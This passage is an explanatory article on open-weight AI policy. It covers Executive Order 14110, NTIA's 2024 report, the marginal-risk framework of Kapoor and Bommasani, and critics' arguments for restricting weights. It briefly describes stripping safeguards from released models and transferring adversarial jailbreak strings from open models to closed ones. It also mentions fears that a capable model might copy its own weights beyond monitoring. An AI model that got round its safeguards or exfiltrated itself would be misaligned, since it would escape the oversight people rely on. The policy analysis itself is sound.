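# Academic marginal-risk research and the 2024 NTIA report on open-weight AI models

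## Open model weights and the question put to the Commerce Department

An open-weight artificial intelligence (AI) model is one with publicly downloadable weights, the numbers that determine its output. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised President Joe Biden to monitor the risks of publishing such weights but not to restrict publication for the time being. Five months earlier, a group led by researchers at Princeton and Stanford had argued for judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what people can already do with tools such as other AI models and search engines. NTIA's staff used a test of the same name. The researchers may have influenced NTIA's advice, or NTIA may have taken only the name from them and would have given the same advice anyway.

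### What publication changes

An AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers in those calculations. During training, an algorithm adjusts them until the outputs come close to what the developer wants. NTIA (2024) noted when it announced its public consultation that someone who has the weights does not need to train the model from scratch. This matters most for foundation models, which developers train on broad data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Training one takes a great deal of money and computing power. Adapting a finished one takes far less of both, and less skill.

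Most people who use AI never handle the weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends a request over the internet, and the company's computers run the model and return the result. A model offered this way is called closed. The company can see the requests, filter them, block an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, users run their own copy on their own machine or on rented computers, and they do not have to send anything back to the developer. A hospital can therefore use the model on patient records without sending them to anyone, but the developer also cannot see what a fraudster does with it.

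*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a seven-step scale from closed to open release. Google DeepMind's Flamingo was at the closed end, since nobody outside the company could use it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was further along, because outsiders could send it requests but could not inspect it. The last three steps all involve published weights. Meta released the weights of Llama 2, BLOOM came with weights, code and training data under some restrictions on use, and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX came with all of these and no such restrictions. Here, "open" refers only to these three steps. "Open source", the phrase newspapers tend to use, is looser and often wrong, because the standard definition of open-source software forbids restrictions on who may use it, and many developers of open-weight models impose them. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for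 example, restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

Developers commonly build in safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests. People who have the weights can remove these safeguards and share the altered model. Users find ways around the safeguards on closed models too, so Bommasani and colleagues warned against drawing too sharp a line between open and closed models. But the company that runs a closed model can watch for such attempts and respond. NTIA judged in its 2024 report to the President, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, that these countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

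A developer also cannot take the weights back. A site that hosts models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a file, but everyone who has already downloaded it can keep it and share it. NTIA's staff gave the example of the company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that passes files directly between users so that no single party controls distribution. A licence offers little protection, because a malicious user can ignore it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, states that developers of closed models can detect misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access and withdraw a model, and that publication permanently ends all of these options.

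The same permanence is part of the appeal of open weights. A business that builds on a closed model depends on a supplier who may change or retire it, whereas a downloaded copy stays as it is. Published weights also let universities and small firms work on models they could never afford to train, and some kinds of safety research need direct access to the weights. Because the benefits and the harm both come from publishing the weights, a government cannot easily stop the harm while keeping the benefits.

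It can also correct too much caution more easily than too little. It can lift a restriction that proves too cautious, though the research and business lost in the meantime are gone. If it permits publication and later finds that it was too lax, it can stop the next model but cannot recall the one already published.

### What the President asked for

President Biden asked the Commerce Department to consider open model weights in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023 and which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). According to the opening of Section 4.6, widely available weights can greatly help innovation but can also endanger security, for example because people can strip out a model's safeguards.

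The President then gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to hold a public consultation and, based on the responses, send him a report with recommendations on policy and regulation. She was to act through the Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information, who also heads NTIA, and to consult the Secretary of State. The public consultation was to include companies, academics, civil society and others. It had to cover the risks that arise when people alter models or remove their safeguards, the benefits to innovation and research (including AI safety research), and the voluntary, regulatory or international measures that might manage the risks and preserve the benefits.

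Biden required the department to hear from academics, so outside experts could contribute from the start. He also asked about risks and benefits without telling the department what to compare them with. The wording of section 4.6 therefore allowed officials to list either every harm that someone might do with an open-weight model or only the harms that the same person could not do with a closed model or library books.

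The assignment applied to a particular class of models. Under section 3(k) of the order, a "dual-use foundation model" is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, a method in which the model learns from the data themselves without people labelling each example.
- It contains "at least tens of billions of parameters", parameters being, for present purposes, the weights.
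- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards against such uses do not exempt a model from the definition.

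The definition treats size and danger as separate conditions, and a model can meet one without the other. NTIA's staff took the size condition to exclude models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They acknowledged this as a limitation, since many capable open-weight models were smaller than that and newer small models could match older large ones. Bommasani and colleagues considered sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults among the better-documented harms from open models, and pointed out that the image generators behind them took vastly fewer resources to train than the large models lawmakers had in mind. Some of the best-documented harm may therefore have come from models outside the President's question. When NTIA asked for comments, it said it was also interested in hearing about models outside the definition.

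### An adviser without powers

NTIA usually works on broadband access and the use of radio spectrum. NTIA (2024) describes the agency as the executive-branch agency that advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, noted when the consultation opened that it had no regulatory authority. Its report was therefore advice, and if it had recommended a ban on publishing weights, the ban would have taken effect only if someone with the power to impose it had acted.

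Section 4.6 of the order placed no duty on any developer. In section 4.2, however, Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies developing dual-use foundation models to report on their training runs, who holds the model weights and how they protect the weights from theft.

The main dates are these:

- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 13 December 2023: the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Stanford, Stanford HAI (2023), publishes the policy brief by Bommasani and colleagues.
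- 20 February 2024: NTIA's chief counsel signs a request for comment, the published call for written public views with which US agencies open a consultation. NTIA announces it the next day, and the Federal Register (2024) prints it on 26 February.
- 27 February 2024: this is the date on the full academic paper, in which Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, develop the marginal-risk framework with a large group of co-authors.
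- 27 March 2024: the comment period closes. NTIA (2024) counted 332 written comments.
- 26 July 2024: the 270 days run out. The White House announces, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), that the report is ready and will soon be public.
- 30 July 2024: NTIA releases the report.

Biden assigned the task six weeks before the Stanford brief appeared, so the brief, which mentions the assignment, cannot have prompted it. NTIA's staff knew of the brief by February, when they cited it in the request for comment. The full paper is dated one day after the request appeared in print, too late for the finished paper to have shaped the request, though conversations or drafts might have. The paper did appear early enough to reach the officials who wrote the report. Kapoor and Bommasani, in turn, took their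 definition of an open model from the executive order and from NTIA.

### Four things that experts might have changed

Officials' public tone shifted over these months. In February 2024 Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, explained the inquiry by saying that early conversations about openness had "engendered fear" of releasing the most advanced models without adequate safeguards. In July he told the Associated Press that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report took "a more balanced view". *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) described the report as the US government's first on the dispute between companies that wanted models closed and those that wanted them open.

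How much of that shift did outside experts cause, and would the government have reached the same position without them? "Influence" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

Experts might have changed NTIA's vocabulary. A month after the request for comment, Davidson told a panel that his agency had "already learned" to focus on the "marginal or differential risks and benefits of open weights", according to CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models*. It sounds as if the agency learned this from someone else, although Davidson does not say whom in the quoted remark. Influence on vocabulary is the easiest kind to find, because a reader can compare two texts. It may also matter least, since officials can adopt a phrase without changing how they think.

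Marginal-risk research might have changed the question that officials asked. Comparing an open-weight model with a baseline, such as closed models or ordinary web search, changes what counts as evidence. If a model gives instructions that are also in a public encyclopaedia, an official listing dangers would count that against the model, while an official asking what risk the model adds would give it little weight.

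The academic work might have changed the conclusion, which was to leave publication unrestricted for now, but this does not follow from the report's vocabulary or from the question put to the Commerce Department. An agency could compare open-weight models with a baseline, find the added risk large, and recommend restrictions. It could also decline to restrict them for reasons of competition or foreign policy without mentioning marginal risk. The academic work's influence on the conclusion is the difference between what the government decided and what it would have decided without that work. Nobody can observe that second decision, and the academics were not alone in pushing for openness. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had lobbied for it, and O'Brien reported that Senator JD Vance had spoken up for it before he became Donald Trump's running mate.

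Finally, the academic work might have changed later policy, though this is the least direct of its possible effects. The process was interrupted when Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NTIA's report had then been public for less than six months. A later policy that resembles NTIA's advice may have drawn on the report or may have been developed independently.

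## The marginal-risk framework and what its authors asked of the government

In a paper with 23 co-authors, Kapoor and Bommasani argued that no one can judge how dangerous it is to publish a model's weights without comparing publication with what people can already do. They added that most of the studies they examined had not made this comparison in full. According to Kapoor and Bommasani, the paper grew out of a workshop in September 2023, so the work began a month before President Biden signed his executive order on AI.

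### Five properties, and the benefits that follow

Kapoor and Bommasani start from five properties that separate open-weight models from closed ones:

- More people can get hold of them. A developer may limit who can download the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model in March 2023 to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and the weights quickly leaked.
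- Users can customise them more deeply, for example by training them further on new data (fine-tuning) or by compressing them.
- Users can adapt and run them on their own hardware.
- The developer cannot withdraw them.
- The developer cannot see or moderate what people do with them. There is a partial exception: a company that hosts an open-weight model for customers knows which model they are using, so the developer could arrange some monitoring with the host.

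The co-authors trace both the benefits and the dangers of open-weight models to these properties. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say to all its users, whereas people who customise an open-weight model can decide this for themselves. The co-authors think this matters more as more of people's news and conversations pass through AI models. Customising also helps innovation; for instance, developers have adapted open models to Thai.

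Open weights also help scientists, including those whose research doesn't need the weights themselves. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes earlier experiments hard to repeat. Some research needs a model without safety filters. One group wanted to simulate how people behave online, including their toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. Outside auditors and journalists can examine published weights more closely than a service. Applications that depend on a single model share its faults, but customised copies differ from one another, so they are less likely to fail all at once.

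The co-authors qualify each of these claims. Published weights do not reveal what data the developer used or how it treated its workers. Developers of open models usually lack the records of user conversations that help improve closed models. Open weights may increase competition among companies that build applications, but they do little to reduce concentration in the market for chips and computing power. The co-authors also concede that the size of the economic benefits is "largely undocumented" and ask competition regulators to measure it, so their case for openness was partly theoretical, as was much of the case against it.

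### The six steps

Kapoor and Bommasani limit marginal risk to the risk that open-weight models add through intentional misuse. To assess it, they adapt threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. The analyst goes through six steps for each misuse vector, or specific way of doing harm. One such vector is spear-phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to one victim.

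1. Threat identification. The analyst names the misuse vector and says who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone scammer works differently from a state. The category must also be narrow enough: writing malicious software and finding flaws in other people's software are both "cybersecurity" risks, but each needs its own analysis.
2. Existing risk. How much of this harm happens without open-weight models? Criminals can write spear-phishing emails by hand, and some succeed.
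3. Existing defences. The analyst lists what already protects people, both technical and legal. Email providers filter suspicious messages, operating systems warn about dangerous attachments, and fraud is a crime.
4. Evidence of marginal risk. With the existing risk and defences established, the analyst asks what publication adds. If a filter catches a malicious email whether a person or a model wrote it, the addition may be small. It is also small if a model repeats what is on Wikipedia. It is larger if the model makes a new kind of harm possible, or produces so much material that a defence gives way. The co-authors fear this for the police, who may not cope with a flood of AI-generated child sexual abuse material.
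5. Ease of defending against the new risk. Defences change in response to a threat, and defenders can download the weights too. The analyst therefore estimates how much risk would remain after people had adjusted, as well as how much there would be on the day of release.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions. The analyst states what the answer depends on, such as how fast models will improve, how cheap they will be to run and how quickly criminals will adapt.

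Analysts need the existing risk and defences as a baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. Without that baseline, a researcher can show that a model produces alarming output and still not know whether anyone is in more danger than before.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The analyst also has to choose a baseline to compare the release with. Kapoor and Bommasani allow several, including hypothetical ones, and the choice can matter more than any measurement. In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of fraud. Of these, 20 would succeed with only web search, 50 if they also had a closed model with safeguards that stop some of them, and 70 if they had an older open-weight model that anyone can already download. A company then publishes a better open-weight model, and 80 succeed.

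| Baseline (invented figures) | Successes before | Successes after | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Closed model | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Weights already published | 70 | 80 | 10 |

All three answers are correct, so a campaigner for restrictions could accurately cite 60 and a campaigner against them could accurately cite 10. Which number matters depends on the decision. An official deciding whether to block this one release needs the last row, because the older weights are already out and nobody can recall them. Measuring how open-weight models as a group have affected the fraud rate requires a comparison with a world without any of them, so the official would need one of the other two rows.

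The middle row depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. If the fraudsters could get round all of them, the closed model might help 75 people instead of 50, and the marginal risk would fall from 30 to 5. This is why the co-authors warn against assuming that a closed release is safe. New defences also change the result. If banks responded to the release with a check that stopped five of the 80 frauds, the marginal risk in the last row would fall from 10 to 5.

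### What seven earlier studies had left out

Kapoor and Bommasani then applied the six steps to existing research. They chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors that people had linked to open models: Hazell (2023) on spear-phishing, the cybersecurity part of Seger and colleagues (2023), Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on biological weapons, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos (2023) on sexual images of people who had not consented, and Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on child sexual abuse material. They scored whether each study dealt with each step fully, partly or not at all.

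| Misuse vector | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Marginal risk | Ease of defence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | full | part | none | none | part | none |
| Cybersecurity | part | none | part | none | part | none |
| Disinformation | full | part | none | none | part | full |
| Biological weapons | full | none | part | none | none | none |
| Voice-cloning scams | full | part | part | part | part | full |
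| Sexual images without consent | full | part | none | part | part | none |
| Child sexual abuse material | full | full | full | full | full | full |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete. Nearly all described the threat clearly, but four offered no evidence of marginal risk. Musser, for example, showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but did not count the cost of spreading it, which includes running fake accounts and evading moderators. The co-authors thought that cost was likely to be much larger than the cost of writing.

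The biological weapons study had the most direct bearing on policy. Gopal and colleagues at MIT examined what a malicious person could learn from an open model about obtaining a virus that could cause a pandemic. They concluded that "avoiding model weight proliferation appears to be necessary", which Kapoor and Bommasani read as effectively a call to ban open foundation models. But the MIT group did not check how much of the same information was on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made this comparison, and neither found that people with a language model were significantly better at finding the information than people with the internet alone. These results don't show that the models made no difference, but they weaken the case for a ban proposed without any such comparison.

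Thiel and his colleagues had completed every step. They measured the existing risk, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They traced most of the computer-generated material to Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, and explained that watermarks had not helped because users had disabled them. They described how such images could victimise abused children again and make it harder for police to find real victims. They also discussed possible defences and the shortcomings of each.

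The co-authors wrote that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed, but that it does not by itself demonstrate that open models increase the risk. Their survey covers only one study per misuse vector, so it is a sample of the literature rather than a review. They also did not require a study to have set out to compare open models with anything. The survey therefore supports the claim that these studies had not settled the question, but not that the risk was low. Kapoor and Bommasani warned that evidence of minimal marginal risk today does not rule out risk in the future.

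### Two cases worked through

To show the method in use, Kapoor and Bommasani made preliminary assessments of two misuse vectors. The results were opposite.

One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find exploitable flaws in other software. The possible attackers range from individual hackers to states. Much of the risk already exists, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender must deal with all of them. Attackers have long had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program strange inputs until it breaks. Defenders have these tools too, and they layer their protections so that a single flaw does not expose everything. Some also pay outsiders to report flaws.

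The co-authors knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating this search with open-weight models. Sellers on the dark web claimed their products could do it, but it was unclear whether open models powered them. Closed models did not look much safer, because a programmer repairing code and a criminal attacking it may type the same request, and the company that runs the model can hardly tell them apart. The co-authors gave ChatGPT and the open-weight Llama 2 the same piece of code with a known flaw, and both models identified it. Because they used only one sample, this was an illustration rather than a test.

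On the ease of defence, the co-authors noted that Google had used language models to extend the reach of a popular fuzzer and to explain what malicious files do. Defenders also have better access than attackers to the systems they protect, which gives them more data for a model to analyse. The co-authors judged the marginal risk to be low, on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

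The other case was digitally altering pictures of real people into sexual images without their consent. Those responsible are mostly individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and their targets include people they know as well as public figures. This harm also predates open foundation models. People have long used Photoshop for it, and a Telegram bot using simpler technology produced more than 100,000 such images of women. Existing defences were weak because the software runs on ordinary computers and had already spread widely, though social media platforms can remove images, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them.

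Here the co-authors found strong evidence that open models had made things worse. A user can fine-tune an open image model to depict one particular person, and once someone shares that version, people with no skill in Photoshop can use it. The developer of a closed image model can block such requests, but users of an open one can easily get round any block. In one incident, teenage girls in a Spanish town found that someone had made fake nude images of them.

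Defending against this misuse looked difficult. Many of the models run on an iPhone or a laptop, so preventing their spread is generally not feasible, and laws against making or sharing the images may achieve little where people exchange them anonymously or in encrypted chats. Even if future models had robust safeguards, people would keep misusing those already released. The co-authors judged the marginal risk considerable.

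Yet they did not conclude that governments should restrict the weights of image models in general. They thought it feasible and warranted to act against versions made specifically for this purpose and against the distribution of the images. They concluded from the large marginal risk that something should be done, and used the assessment of defences to decide where. This matters for reading their advice to NTIA, because they did not favour closing models even in their worst case.

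### What the framework cannot decide

Kapoor and Bommasani say that the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it cannot weigh the marginal benefits of a release against its marginal risk and does not count what society would lose if the developer kept the model closed. They also say that it cannot account for harm that nobody has thought of. Finally, they say that it can show that several parties need to act together, such as model developers and social media platforms against sexual images, but gives none of them a reason to do so.

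The co-authors also left out some dangers. In a footnote, they set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", in which AI systems themselves threaten humanity's survival. Their definition also covers only intentional misuse, which excludes accidents. Critics have objected both to these omissions and to the idea of marginal risk itself. The omissions alone mean that a finding of low marginal risk could not justify publication without further argument.

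### From the framework to advice

In a December 2023 Stanford brief for policymakers, Bommasani and colleagues combined the comparison with an argument that governments should often act downstream of the model, at a later point in the chain of events that leads to harm. Someone who asks a model about a pathogen still needs expertise and equipment to produce it in a laboratory, so a government can screen the customers of companies that sell biological sequences. A propagandist still needs an audience, and online platforms control the reach of a post. A spear-phishing email is usually dangerous because of the malicious software that comes with it, which browsers and operating systems can stop.

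They allowed that openness matters in some cases, such as voice-cloning scams, where a closed service can deter criminals by requiring a credit card and tracing a recording to the customer who made it.

Much of the brief concerns laws that do not mention open models but would burden them more than closed ones. If the law made developers liable for whatever people did with their models, a company that published weights would be responsible for versions it had never seen. Such a company also could not comply with a law requiring a watermark in everything a model produced, because the watermarking methods available for language models at the time stopped working once someone modified the model. Bommasani and colleagues also saw a perverse incentive in copyright law, since a developer that publishes its training data is easier to sue than one that hides it, even if both used the same material.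 They asked governments to consult developers of open models before legislating.

The paper repeated the warnings about liability and watermarks. It also recommended that public funding agencies pay for research on the risks and keep that research independent of model developers' interests. Kapoor and Bommasani wrote that if the research showed significant marginal risk, governments could consider further measures, such as stronger defences downstream.

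On 27 March 2024, the last day for comments, 21 researchers sent NTIA a letter of 13 numbered points, which Stanford HAI (2024) published. They began with marginal risk, asking NTIA to put the concept at the front of its report and to direct government agencies to carry out marginal-risk assessments, fund research on them and use them when buying technology. They summarised the framework in five parts, combining existing risks and existing defences into one, and reported the results of the survey and the two worked cases.

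They then told the agency that there was "limited available evidence at present for the NTIA to make a decisive recommendation". They argued that anyone who claims open models pose a unique risk must show how these models differ from search engines, Wikipedia, open-source software and closed models. They made an exception for child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent, where the risk appeared significant, though they thought the best points of intervention might still be downstream. They called concern about other misuse "warranted" but wanted substantial empirical evidence before the government placed substantive requirements on developers. In the meantime, they said, the government should fund research on both open and closed models and consider making developers disclose more to the public and to the government.

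Although framed as advice to suspend judgement, this favoured open release in practice, because publishing weights was already legal and would stay legal while the government waited for evidence. The signatories also favoured openness themselves. They described open models as a future cornerstone of the US digital economy, and wrote that regulation should "broaden access to safe models and systems, not restrict access to open ones". The framework alone does not support that conclusion, since it has no way of weighing benefits against risks. The conclusion follows only if those who want restrictions must prove their case first. One can defend that premise on the ground, for example, that the benefits of openness are already visible, or reject it because a government cannot recall weights if the proof arrives too late.

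### Who wrote the paper and who signed the letter

Kapoor and Bommasani's project page lists several of the paper's co-authors at organisations with a stake in openness. They include Joelle Pineau of Meta, Peter Cihon of the code-sharing platform GitHub, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face and Victor Storchan of Mozilla AI, as well as others from EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative. Most co-authors were at universities or other non-commercial bodies, and the paper states that its views are not necessarily those of their employers. A Schmidt Futures programme, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and Stanford funded the paper.

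A reader might reasonably hold this paper to the same standard of independence that its co-authors asked of others. But readers can check most of what matters in it, since an appendix gives the reason for every score in the survey. The co-authors' harshest finding, on sexual images, also went against open models.

Sixteen of the letter's 21 signatories had also co-written the paper. Nine of the paper's co-authors did not sign, including Pineau, Cihon and Jernite, so nobody from Meta, GitHub or Hugging Face is on the letter. Storchan did sign. The five new names are Caroline Meinhardt, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Mihir Kshirsagar, Rohini Kosoglu and Marietje Schaake, who had co-written the Stanford brief. All signed in a personal capacity. NTIA therefore received the letter's argument from a mostly academic group, although the companies' names were on the first page of the paper the letter cited.

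### How the position has developed since

The six steps appear to stand as Kapoor and Bommasani first published them, and their project page still links to the 2024 version. *Position* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue in the field. Its abstract was almost unchanged, except that it named Llama 3 instead of Llama 2 as an example. In October 2024, Bommasani and the nine others who wrote the Stanford brief published a journal version in *Science*, which put more weight on the uneven effects of regulation.

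In September 2024, however, seven of the framework paper's co-authors applied the concept more widely, as part of a group of 17 that issued a statement on general AI policy. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) recommended assessing the marginal risk of all AI models against existing technologies such as search engines. Closed models were therefore no longer a baseline, since they were being assessed too. The group listed risks to study, ranging from scams to "extreme risks", and wanted any "highly committal policy" to meet a high standard of evidence. It also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance which policies should follow from which findings. The earlier framework had not linked risk assessments to decisions in this way.

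By 2026 four of the paper's co-authors, Bommasani, Klyman, Longpre and Henderson, had joined researchers with a range of views on openness to write about technical safeguards. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by only 6 to 12 months, and infer that open-weight models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. They leave the marginal-risk framework in place and turn to a different task, making published models harder to misuse, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data.

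Developers have taken up the concept too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint work of the Chinese model developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI. It weighs openness against its marginal risks at each of six stages of risk management, from identifying the risks to governing them. Its conclusion is more cautious than the Stanford letter's. Because a developer loses control once the weights are out, Tse, Galeev and colleagues would act at a lower level of dangerous capability for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

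In one of the two worked cases, the co-authors rated the risk from automated vulnerability detection as low in 2024, partly because they expected defenders to keep their advantage. The greatest change since then concerns that assumption. In 2025 one of the co-authors, Dawn Song, helped write *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025), which applied marginal risk to cybersecurity as a whole. It concluded that advanced AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, although most AI-driven attacks on software were still research demonstrations. The paper compared AI with traditional methods of attack, not open models with closed ones, so its result does not by itself show that publishing weights is dangerous. But the models have also improved. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in April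 2026 two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability the institute had ever observed. Under the framework's own sixth step, the low rating depends on its assumptions, so an analyst who wanted to use that rating today would have to redo the assessment.

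## The case for restricting weights and the objections to marginal risk

Kapoor and Bommasani assessed the models of early 2024, but most people who wanted to restrict open weights were worried about later models. Several of them agreed that the models already published probably could not cause a catastrophe. They argued, however, that if a government waited until someone published a model that could, the government would have no way to take that model back.

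### A release that nobody can undo

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Seger and several of her co-authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They conceded that open release had brought substantial net benefits so far. Their argument concerned models that match or outperform people across a broad range of mental tasks, and extreme risks, which they defined as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They thought existing models arguably did not pose risks this severe, but that it was prudent to assume the next generation might.

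They explain why safeguards do not survive publication. Some safeguards are separate pieces of code that check a model's output, and users of the image model Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter by deleting a single line. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, which a user can train away without anyone else seeing the data used to do it. A user with suitable data, computing power and skill can also add dangerous abilities that the developer left out. A developer's safety tests therefore don't cover the versions that other people make from the released model.

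Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards on other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of the open models Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to compute strings of characters that make a model obey a harmful request when added to the request. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Defenders of openness often point to open-source software, where many people find and fix faults in the code, but Seger and colleagues doubted that this would carry over to highly capable models. Finding a flaw in a model takes a lot of time and money, and there is often no straightforward fix. Developers also cannot make anyone install a fix, and a criminal who profits from the flaw has good reason to keep the old version. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, added another difference on behalf of the Center for a New American Security, a think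 tank. Faulty software mainly endangers its own users, and publishing the code helps to protect them. With a powerful model, users may also harm other people, whom publishing the weights does not protect in this way.

A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are public. Seger and colleagues wrote that some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially", but expected that some of these might become safe to publish once society had better defences. Until then, developers could give researchers and auditors controlled access, or release a model in stages. They also wanted risk assessments to consider how people might alter a model. Where the stakes were high enough, they wanted governments to enforce safety measures through liability, licensing or fines.

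The case was weakest on timing. On biological weapons, the group relied on a warning from Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. After testing by biosecurity experts, the company had reported that a model without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. It called the effect "likely small today" but thought it could become substantial within two to three years. This was a claim about marginal risk, but the part that mattered for policy was a forecast.

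### What the critics asked for

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made the most detailed request about biology in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. It wanted the government to concentrate on two dangers: that a model would make it much easier to bring back a virus that is extinct or exists only in laboratories, or to create a new one that could start a pandemic. It asked for tests of whether models increase either danger, and for the government to consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access to a model exceeded the benefits.

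Export controls would be one way to impose such limits. They can apply even to technical information shared within the United States, and the centre thought the Commerce Department could conceivably use them to stop a developer from posting dangerous weights online. It asked NTIA to work out which capabilities would justify this, and whether people could get similar models from countries outside US control. The centre was "not suggesting" that the department impose export controls on these models "today", but it wanted the rules ready in case they became necessary.

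The centre also wanted officials to look beyond chatbots to biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as DNA sequences. Evo, a tool with published weights, had seven billion parameters, fewer than the President's definition required. As a precaution, its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, from its training data. Less than a month after the release, someone had trained it further on the protein shells of a type of virus that infects people. The centre used this example to show that a developer's decision to leave out a capability is "far from final" once the weights are public. It did not suggest that this work was harmful.

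The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley (MIRI 2024) was chiefly concerned that people might lose control of future AI systems. It wanted to set a precedent that developers should publish weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. It asked the government to audit developers and prevent releases that were not in the public interest. One of its fears was that a capable model might copy its own weights somewhere nobody could monitor it. It thought large developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but smaller or less careful groups running a published copy might not. Kapoor and Bommasani left such dangers out of their framework. Yet MIRI said that current models probably could not do such things, and it counted the needs of outside researchers as a reason to make current models more open.

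MIRI also asked for rules that could change quickly. The President's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. MIRI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model at the threshold with an eighth of the computation and would not have to report it. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could adjust thresholds quickly and was required to base them on forecasts.

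The Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) mainly recommended that the government get better at predicting when developers might build highly capable AI, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Anthony Barrett, whose comment NTIA quotes, wanted developers to begin with controlled access and publish the weights only after a sufficient period without substantial harm.

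Withers was more concerned with rival states. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China partly to slow Chinese development of powerful models, but a Chinese laboratory could download an American model that it might not have been able to train. He suggested that the government might discourage publication of the most advanced models and encourage the spread of models roughly level with China's best, or slightly ahead, so that Chinese developers came to depend on them.

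The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, responded in June 2024 to a Senate roadmap for AI policy with requests to Congress. It wanted developers of both open and closed models to test their most powerful models in a secure government facility before deployment, along with any others thought to pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It also supported a bill to control exports of AI systems, with an amendment under which publishing certain open weights would count as an export. And it wanted developers of models above a certain size to be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that such liability rules would be particularly hard on companies that publish weights. Four months earlier, in its *Response to Request for Information* (2024), the institute had asked NIST,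 the federal standards agency, to consider guidance for open models.

The critics mostly wanted the government to decide in advance what would make a model too dangerous to publish, and to be able to stop its release. None of their proposals was a general ban on open weights. They doubted, for four reasons, that marginal risk would let the government act in time.

### Who has to prove what

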